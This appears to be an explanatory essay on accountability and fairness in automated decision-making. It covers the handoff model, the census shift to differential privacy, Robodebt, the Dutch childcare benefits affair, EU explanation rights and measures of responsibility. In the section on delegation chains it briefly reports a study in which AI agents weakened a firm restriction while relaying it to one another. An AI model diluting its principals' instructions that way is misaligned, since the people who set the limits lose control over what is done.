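# Keeping Fairness and Accountability When Human Functions Pass to AI and Robots

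## What changes when a machine takes over a human function?

Software now helps to decide who receives a welfare payment, which applicants get a job interview and when a car brakes. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, also give parts of their tasks to other AI agents. Each of these transfers is a handoff, in which a function, or part of one, moves from one component of a system to another. The study of handoffs draws on law, computer science, philosophy and public administration, and much of it concerns how handoffs affect fairness and accountability. For example, a welfare office can keep paying benefits after it adopts software, even though nobody in the office can explain a refusal anymore.

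*The Symmetry Between Bruno Latour and Martin Heidegger* (Riis, 2008) compares Heidegger's account of technology with that of Latour, the French sociologist who gave the example of a speed bump taking over from a police officer. Both make drivers slow down. An officer can wave an ambulance through, but can also stop drivers of one race more often than others. The bump slows every vehicle, which removes both the officer's prejudice and the officer's mercy. A driver can argue with an officer at the roadside and later contest the ticket in court. With a bump, the driver would have to take the complaint to the highways department engineer who chose its height some years ago.

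### The handoff model

In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan and philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum offer a method for analyzing cases where a machine takes over a human function. They argue that replacing one part of a system with another that does the same job can change the system's ethics and politics, even if the job itself is unaffected, because different kinds of parts do the same job in different ways. They object to the engineering habit of assuming that such a replacement leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

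An analyst who uses the handoff model compares five elements of the system before and after the change. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) puts these elements as plain questions. The function is what the system does and how it does it. The components are the system's human and technical pieces. The analyst also looks at how the components engage, meaning where they connect, and at the mode of action, which is how one component acts on another. The trigger is whatever prompted the change.

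When a speed bump replaces a police officer, the function appears to stay the same, but the components now include an engineer instead of the officer. The point of contact moves from the driver's window to the car's wheels, and the mode of action changes from a threat of punishment to physical force. The trigger might be a child's death or a cut in the police budget. The difference matters because a town that wanted to save money has less reason to check whether the bumps are in the right places. An analyst can use the model's five elements to identify the choices involved, but the model does not determine whether the town should keep the bump.

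Mulligan and Nissenbaum also apply the model to the phone lock. Phones acquired passcodes and later fingerprint or face recognition, all to keep other people out. Yet the change shifted the roles of owners and developers and altered the threats to the owner's privacy. An owner can refuse to give up a passcode, but somebody else can press a sleeping owner's finger to the sensor. The law may also treat the two differently, which few people who switched to a fingerprint for convenience are likely to have considered. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. Techdirt's *State Appeals Court Says Unlocking A Phone With A Fingerprint Doesn't Violate* reported that a Minnesota appeals court held that unlocking a phone with a fingerprint is no more testimony than a blood draw. Not all American courts have agreed since.

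### How the US census changed its method

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed population figures, but Title 13 of the US Code also requires it to keep each person's answers confidential. These duties can conflict in small areas, where a table can reveal information about an individual. If a block has one resident over ninety, the row for that age group describes one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that zip code, birth date and gender alone could identify almost 90 percent of respondents to the 1990 census.

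Up to 2010 the Bureau's statisticians dealt with this by swapping some records and suppressing some tables. They kept the details secret because anyone who knew them could start to undo the alterations. For the 2020 census the Bureau, under its chief scientist John Abowd, replaced those methods with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures before publication. Abdu and colleagues reconstructed the change from public documents. The episode is a handoff, even though the Bureau had used computers all along, because an algorithm now made many of the decisions that statisticians had made about particular records and tables.

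Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns answers into published figures. Take two sets of census answers, A and B, that are identical except that B lacks one person. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(B) ∈ S),

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. In words, someone who studies the published table can learn little about whether any one person is in the data, because the table was almost as likely to come out that way without them. The number ε (epsilon) fixes how much "almost" allows. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. A small ε therefore gives strong privacy and noisy figures, and a large ε gives the reverse.

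The definition rules out publishing exact counts. Suppose the Bureau publishes the exact population of a block, the smallest unit of census geography, as 13, and without one resident it would have been 12. The probability of publishing "13" is then 1 under A and 0 under B, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau had left several figures unaltered for every block, including total population, voting-age population and the number of housing units. In 2020 it added noise to the reported population of every area smaller than a state, including blocks. The National Congress of American Indians asked it to keep state-level data for tribal areas exact, and the Bureau refused. Somebody had to decide whose uses of the data mattered enough to exempt from noise, but from outside that decision looked like a technical setting.

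Influence moved to theoretical computer scientists, who joined the working groups of two census oversight committees. Some also helped put the method into practice under contract. Demographers and political advocates found that their expertise no longer let them follow how the Bureau protected confidentiality. The Bureau's own statisticians lost influence too. They had previously argued over many separate swapping and suppression choices, then judged how much protection resulted. Now the main decisions were the value of ε and how to divide that privacy budget across the data, and the level of protection followed from the mathematics.

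This seemed to improve accountability in one respect. Differential privacy still works when an attacker knows the method, so the Bureau could publish details it had always hidden. It put the source code on GitHub and, between 2018 and 2021, released six sets of demonstration data, made by running the new algorithm on the 2010 answers, so that users could see how the noise changed figures they knew. It also held workshops and webinars and consulted tribal leaders. Distrust persisted. The National Congress of American Indians feared "inaccurate and unusable" data, and people who organise census participation asked why they should bother if the results would be so noisy.

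The Census Bureau's code helped only people who could read it, and the Bureau had few intermediaries whom demographers or tribal governments already trusted. The disclosures also made users doubt earlier census figures. Most had taken those figures as the plain truth until the Bureau's openness about the new method revealed that it had been altering data for years.

The Bureau also could not reveal the details of the old method or of the test attack it had run on its own published data, so outsiders could not compare the two systems. It withheld the "noisy measurement files", which held the figures after noise was added but before a clean-up step turned impossible results, such as −48.12 residents, into whole numbers of zero or more. Over 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the files in 2021. The Bureau at first refused, partly because it feared that more than one "true"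 data set would confuse the public, then released a version based on 2010 data in April 2023.

Consultation centred on ε. By then the Bureau had largely settled what confidentiality should mean, because it read Title 13 as deciding the matter. As the Data Foundation, a policy organisation, puts it, "a policy choice can hide inside technical work".

The openness did lead to changes in the system. At a workshop, users discovered that the clean-up step was distorting the data, and the Bureau changed the system's structure. It also settled on a much higher ε than it had first proposed, and credited users' comments on the demonstration data. Abdu and colleagues' evidence about the distrust comes from one case, with no comparison. The argument over noise coincided with a presidential election, a fight over a citizenship question and a lawsuit from Alabama, and nobody can say how much suspicion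 there would have been without them. Their remedy, trusted experts inside each affected community, is plausible, but the Bureau never tried it on any scale, so the case cannot show that it works.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce reversed the handoff with *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, as reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening (broader categories, larger areas) the preferred method, allows suppression as a last resort and bans noise from every statistical product. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment.

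The order did not restore the Bureau's 2010 method of swapping records, because swapping is neither coarsening nor suppression. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that the order confines both agencies to techniques from the early 1970s. Dwork helped invent differential privacy and is not neutral, but the Bureau's own leaders also concede that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. In August they said that they were discontinuing no data products, according to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. Both statements can be true if the products continue but contain less data.

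### Who answers, to whom, and for what

Loose use of the word "accountability" confused the census dispute. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. Anyone who calls a system accountable should therefore be able to say who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. Publishing code covers, at best, part of the "for what". Data users could comment on ε, but they could not make the Bureau act on their comments. Alabama went to a federal court, which did have that power, and accused the Bureau of having "intentionally skewed" the redistricting data. A machine can produce a log, or even a fluent explanation, but it cannot be the party that answers, because no court can penalise it or deter it with the threat of a penalty. An accountable system therefore needs a person or an organisation to answer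 for it.

Responsibility is a wider idea, with at least four meanings. Suppose an ambulance hits a speed bump and the jolt injures the patient. The bump, the ambulance driver and the contractor who built the bump too high all have causal responsibility, because each contributed to the injury. Role responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of checking the height, say the town's highways engineer, and it exists before anything goes wrong. A person has moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, only if they knew of the danger, or had good reason to find out, and could have acted differently. An engineer who threw away a warning letter from the ambulance service meets that test, but one who joined the department last week probably does not. Legal responsibility is whatever statutes and courts assign. It can fall on the town even if nobody there deserves blame, since some laws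 make an organisation pay regardless of fault.

When a police officer at the kerb made a bad decision, the officer usually bore causal, role and moral responsibility for it. Handing the function to a machine separates these three kinds of responsibility. Sometimes the machine causes the harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Fairness also has two parts, outcome and procedure. An outcome is fair if no group bears more than its share of the errors or losses without good reason. A procedure is fair if the people affected get notice, reasons, a hearing before someone who can change the decision, and a way to appeal. Tribal leaders had complaints of both kinds about the census. They feared that noise would distort the figures on which their communities' funding and representation depend. They also objected to how the Bureau had consulted them.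 In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians wrote that the sessions were "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience" and so were not meaningful. Resolving one complaint would not have resolved the other, since the Bureau could have kept every tribal count exact without consulting anyone, or consulted the tribes well and still refused to keep the counts exact. Similarly, someone who always thought the noise was a mistake can object to how the Department of Commerce removed it.

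### Principals, agents and chains

Economists and political scientists often treat accountability as a principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or organisation that has someone else do a task, and the agent is whoever does it. This older sense of "agent" has nothing to do with AI. People delegate because the agent has time or knowledge that they lack, but that same lack makes it hard for them to check the agent's work. A car owner cannot watch everything the mechanic does or tell whether the gearbox needed replacing, and the mechanic earns more by replacing it. The usual remedies are inspection, careful selection, pay that depends on results and the threat of taking one's business elsewhere.

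Some of those remedies rely on the agent's self-interest, such as the wish to keep a salary. A machine has no salary to lose, and in place of self-interest it has whatever its makers built in. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that large language models have preferences about good outcomes that their users did not choose and that come from training and corporate design decisions. A clinic that uses such a model to sort patients has in effect taken on the developer as a second agent, on terms the clinic probably did not write. The paper also grants that AI advice can reach people who could not afford a professional and who might otherwise have no agent at all.

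A machine can also be easier to inspect than a person. Outsiders could look up the Bureau's ε but not a statistician's reasons for swapping two records. But inspection only helps a principal who understands what they are looking at, and most census users did not.

All this assumes a single handoff between two parties. In a delegation chain, each party passes part of its task to the next, and the principal may never learn who did the last part. Instructions can also weaken along the way, as a firm restriction did when AI agents relayed it to one another in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). How much each party decides depends on what it receives. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), a paper on language models that help run computing services, distinguishes three things a model may send to the next component: evidence or candidate options, a finished configuration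 or policy, and an intended action. A component that receives options still makes the main choice, while one that receives a configuration decides only whether and how to adopt it.

Chains of delegation also need records of who is responsible for what. In one design for secure software, a program gives another program only the authority that a request requires, which limits the damage if the recipient is corrupt. But that authority works like a bearer ticket, which anyone holding it can use. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* acknowledges the possible complaint that such systems do not record whom to blame for which action, and looks for a way to both limit the damage and keep that record.

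An investigator can work backwards through a chain one link at a time, but a network has no single path to follow, because one component may serve many principals and several components may feed the same decision. For example, the same census counts go to the people who draw electoral districts, to agencies that distribute money and to officials who plan for disasters. If a rural county loses a clinic, the noise in its population count, the funding formula and the health department's budget may all have contributed. Its residents would have to question the Census Bureau, the drafters of the formula and the department separately, and each could truthfully say that the other two may have contributed.

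## What went wrong when governments automated benefit decisions?

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

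### How Robodebt worked

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments shrink as their earnings rise. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office. For some years the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared the two sets of figures and picked out about 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If the figures still didn't match, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

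Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the steps that followed. The department now sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period and recalculated the benefit. The department planned to process 866,857 past discrepancies this way. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had once handled in a year. The government automated the process to save money, and expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

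The calculation went wrong because it averaged earnings evenly across the year. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lose the job, and then spend 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. (These rates are invented, and the real ones varied.) An income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduces the benefit by A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in all, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty would raise the bill to A$6,435. The recipient owes nothing, even though every figure from the tax office was correct.

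Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, or whose earnings vary only within the range where the formula is a straight line. At the invented rates, a recipient who alternates between A$300 and A$500 loses an average of A$150 a fortnight by either method. Averaging can fail when earnings cross a threshold or when the person was on benefit for only part of the period, and such people were common. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes Professor Whiteford's analysis of data the commission had obtained. He found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, and that significant numbers of recipients were on payments for only part of a financial year. Before Robodebt, officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that it matched what they had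 earned.

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this, because the software treated a missing answer as confirmation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could request payslips and bank statements or compel their production. Instead, it left recipients to find them. Some of the records were five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

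The department could have predicted how many people would fail to answer, because only about 40 percent of recipients made contact in its 2015 pilots. Many of the others had moved house or no longer checked their online account, since their dealings with the welfare office had ended years before. Staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients who replied and confirmed the annual figure, which was often right, got no warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with.

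IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is fair, but the department also made the error without automation. In 2015 it ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient did not respond. Automation made it easy to repeat the error tens of thousands of times, and it removed the officers who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

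### Who warned about Robodebt, and who answered for it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a paper that said the plan would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change.

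By January 2017 the press had published many stories about wrong debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, had already written to the human services minister to explain the averaging error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The social services department supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then used that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

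Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against debts, rejected averaging and set debts aside because an average alone could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in each case but kept averaging other people's incomes. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In 2018 one decision, which relied on an article by the law professor and former tribunal member Terry Carney, led the social services department to consult a law firm. In August the firm gave draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

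Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who found that averages could not support a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In November 2019, five years after the first internal warning, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone.

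The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action brought another A$112 million. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the commission uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026. That averages about A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the payments were due before the end of 2026.

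Holding individuals to account proved much harder. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, but that decision was later overturned, Shepparton News reported. The six were five officials and Morrison, who had since been prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings came out in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled social services officials in 2015 during work on the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three officials.

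It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made in its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission announced in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The inquiries made people explain themselves and judged their conduct, but imposed few consequences, and taxpayers bore most of the cost.

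### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Software was only partly responsible for what people often call an algorithm scandal. An algorithm did discriminate, but the repayments were so large because of a strict reading of the law, and officials made many of the worst decisions without help from software.

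Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimates of income and hours of care. The benefits office settles the amount after the year ends. Officials used to choose which applications to check, but in 2013 a self-learning risk model took over much of that choice. It compared new applications with past ones that officials had marked correct or incorrect and gave each a score between 0 and 1. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

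Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory because entitlement depended on lawful residence, not nationality. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Officials also discriminated without the model. After a tip about possible fraud by a group of Ghanaian applicants, they requested data on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

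A high score led to a check but did not by itself create a debt. The amount a parent then owed depended on the recovery rule. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the office took back the whole year's benefit. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000, a benefit of €10,000 and a share of €2,000 might be able to prove that it had paid only €1,500 of that share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would have to repay the full €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, €11,500 of the costs would count and the benefit would fall to about €9,580, so the family would repay about €420.

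Parents could appeal, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required this result. It changed its interpretation only in October 2019, although the statute had not changed. It later apologised for keeping the harsh interpretation for so long.

Officials' own decisions also caused harm. In 2014, they stopped the benefits of hundreds of clients of an Eindhoven childminding agency they suspected of fraud, before establishing whether each client had done anything wrong. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, which barred those parents from repaying in affordable instalments. The tax authority withheld relevant documents from parents and courts.

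The biased model and the all-or-nothing rule caused different harms. If the office had chosen files at random but kept the rule, it would still have ruined families, though not disproportionately foreign ones. If it had kept the model but used a proportionate rule, non-Dutch parents would still have faced more checks than others, which is wrong, but most of their bills would have been small. A test of the model's fairness could have revealed the unequal scrutiny but would have left the €10,000 demand in place.

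There were early warnings here too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. In August the National Ombudsman reached a similar view in a report on 232 of those families and recommended compensation. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions until the affair became public. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").

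Mark Rutte's government resigned over the report in January 2021, the same month that prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It first estimated that there were about 26,000 such parents, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. The authorities had also placed over a thousand children of affected parents in care, according to official statistics, although that number does not show how many placements the debts caused.

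### Rights to notice, reasons and appeal

Robodebt fell short on every part of a fair procedure. Letters went to old addresses, so some people first learned of a debt from a debt collector. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount, so it was very hard for people to tell a tribunal what was wrong with the calculation. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the department did not respond to its decisions by changing the method for everyone else.

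The parents in the Dutch case had access to independent courts, but the courts agreed with the tax authority. This shows that appeals protect people only if judges are willing to use the discretion they have. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. If the agency does collect during a dispute, a recipient may win the appeal only after months of reduced payments. The commission also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-level decisions that raise important points of law, so that other people can use arguments that have succeeded.

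A public register lists the automated systems an agency uses, what each is for, and ideally the data and rules behind it. It will rarely help a recipient who needs the reasons for a particular bill, but it gives lawyers, journalists and researchers a way to find a faulty method before thousands of people have appealed one by one. A published description of Robodebt's rules would have made it harder to hide averaging from the cabinet. But publicity alone would probably not have stopped the scheme, since the press had widely reported the error by January 2017 and averaging continued for almost three more years.

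Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions by statute, and recipients' protection depends heavily on what that statute contains.

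The word "solely" in Article 22 let organizations avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the machine's result. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to.

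The ruling means that legal duties can now attach to an early link in a delegation chain, not only to the last one. But the court did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and a bank may claim that its staff weigh other things too. How much human reviewers really contribute is a separate question of evidence. It is also uncertain whether the ruling would have helped the Dutch parents. Their scores led to an investigation by an official, so a court would have had to decide whether being investigated is a significant enough effect.

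In February 2025, the court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough. The agency may be able to comply by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a Robodebt recipient, a useful explanation of that kind would have been that entering their actual fortnightly earnings reduces the debt to zero. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material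 to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Act set August 2026 as the article's starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk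 rules on which it depends.

A system like Robodebt in Europe would probably fall outside Article 86 of the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and would protect people better against such a system. Article 86 is better suited to the Dutch risk model, which learned from data and passed its results to officials. If a benefit office uses both kinds of software on the same file, the recipient has to work out which right applies to which step.

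### Reform by late 2026

The Netherlands has ended the all-or-nothing rule. After the 2019 rulings, parliament also gave the benefits office more discretion to reduce disproportionate repayment demands. The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, but agencies had no general legal duty to list their systems. Palmen, whose memo her superiors had set aside, joined the government in 2024 as the state secretary responsible for compensation. The most thorough reform would pay childcare providers directly, so that parents no longer receive large advances that the state may later reclaim. Successive governments have postponed it from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2029.

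Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek confirmed in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the Australian government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The commission counts 57 because its list ends with an unnumbered proposal to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for cabinet documents. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' answers to the Ombudsman. These address the two deceptions it investigated. According to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, ACOSS also credited the government with a channel for welfare advocates and stronger powers for the Ombudsman. But in 2025 there was still no time limit on recovering welfare debts, and debts under review were still collected by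 default.

The government has moved more slowly on regulating automation itself. The commission had recommended a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language notices and published rules, and a body to audit automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In May 2026 the department still described the framework as under "current consideration" (Attorney-General's Department, 2026). Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government named the framework among its AI safety priorities in July.

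Some narrower rules are in place or about to start. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. If officials had followed this guidance in 2015, they would have had to ask parliament to authorise automation. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects, even if a person makes the final decision. However, a general privacy policy is weak notice because it does not tell people that software helped to decide their own case.

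Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that goes further. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, lists the bill's main provisions. Agencies would have to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and have the Ombudsman audit the systems on it. It reached its second reading, when members debate a bill's principles, on the day Chaney introduced it.

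Carney, whose article had helped to expose averaging, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The royal commission had raised a similar worry about politicians who gain from portraying welfare recipients as cheats, and no register or right of appeal would stop them from gaining this way.

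The government's promises have already been tested in aged care. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, an automated tool made the final decisions on older Australians' support packages for most of a year, and staff could not override results they believed were wrong. The government backed down after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate. Chaney says the remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

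## Who is responsible when many people and machines contribute to a harm?

Ministers, lawyers, managers and programmers all contributed to Robodebt, yet years of inquiries ended with findings of corrupt conduct against only two officials. In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

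Thompson preferred to judge people one by one, asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. On this view, "someone else would have done it anyway" is not enough of an excuse, because everyone in a large enough office could say the same. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, since a minister can then resign over something they had no means of knowing about while the subordinates who did know keep their jobs. Thompson also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, since that treats an official who fought a policy the same as the one who designed it.

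Helen Nissenbaum, who later helped develop the handoff model, applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had left out physical safety locks that earlier models had, and the error messages meant little to hospital staff. Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability besides many hands. People treat bugs as inevitable, as if nobody could have prevented the one that did the damage. They also blame the computer, and then tend to stop asking who was responsible. Finally, software companies claim full ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do. All four barriers can be present even when somebody was plainly careless, so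 an investigator's failure to find a culprit is weak evidence that nobody was at fault.

### Measuring each party's share

The excuse that "it would have happened without me" has a precise version. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(1 + k),

where k is the fewest other changes needed before this party's act becomes decisive. A party whose act did not cause the outcome at all gets 0.

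Suppose eleven people vote and one candidate wins 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone. Five others would have had to switch first, making the vote 6–5, before one more switch could reverse it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, any one of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1.

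These shares add up to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second. They need not sum to one because each measures how close one voter came to being decisive, and several voters can be decisive at once.

The same arithmetic shows that adding people to a process does not dilute responsibility when each person has a veto. Suppose three officials must all approve a debt notice before it goes out, and all three do. Each could have stopped it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If any one approval is enough and all three approve, one official's refusal would have stopped the notice only if the other two had also refused, so each official's degree falls to 1/3.

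A degree of responsibility measures causation, regardless of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern distinguish it from blame using the example of a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But all ten had the same information when they fired, so Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. A doctor who unknowingly prescribes a lethal drug can have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0, although a lawyer may argue that the calculation should start from what the doctor ought to have known.

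Even the second measure falls short of moral blame, because it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the first. A lone voter in a 1–0 election and each majority voter in a 100–99 election all score 1, though most people would feel that the lone voter has more to answer for. The result also depends on which causal model the analyst chooses. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, since people's judgements about causes depend heavily on it.

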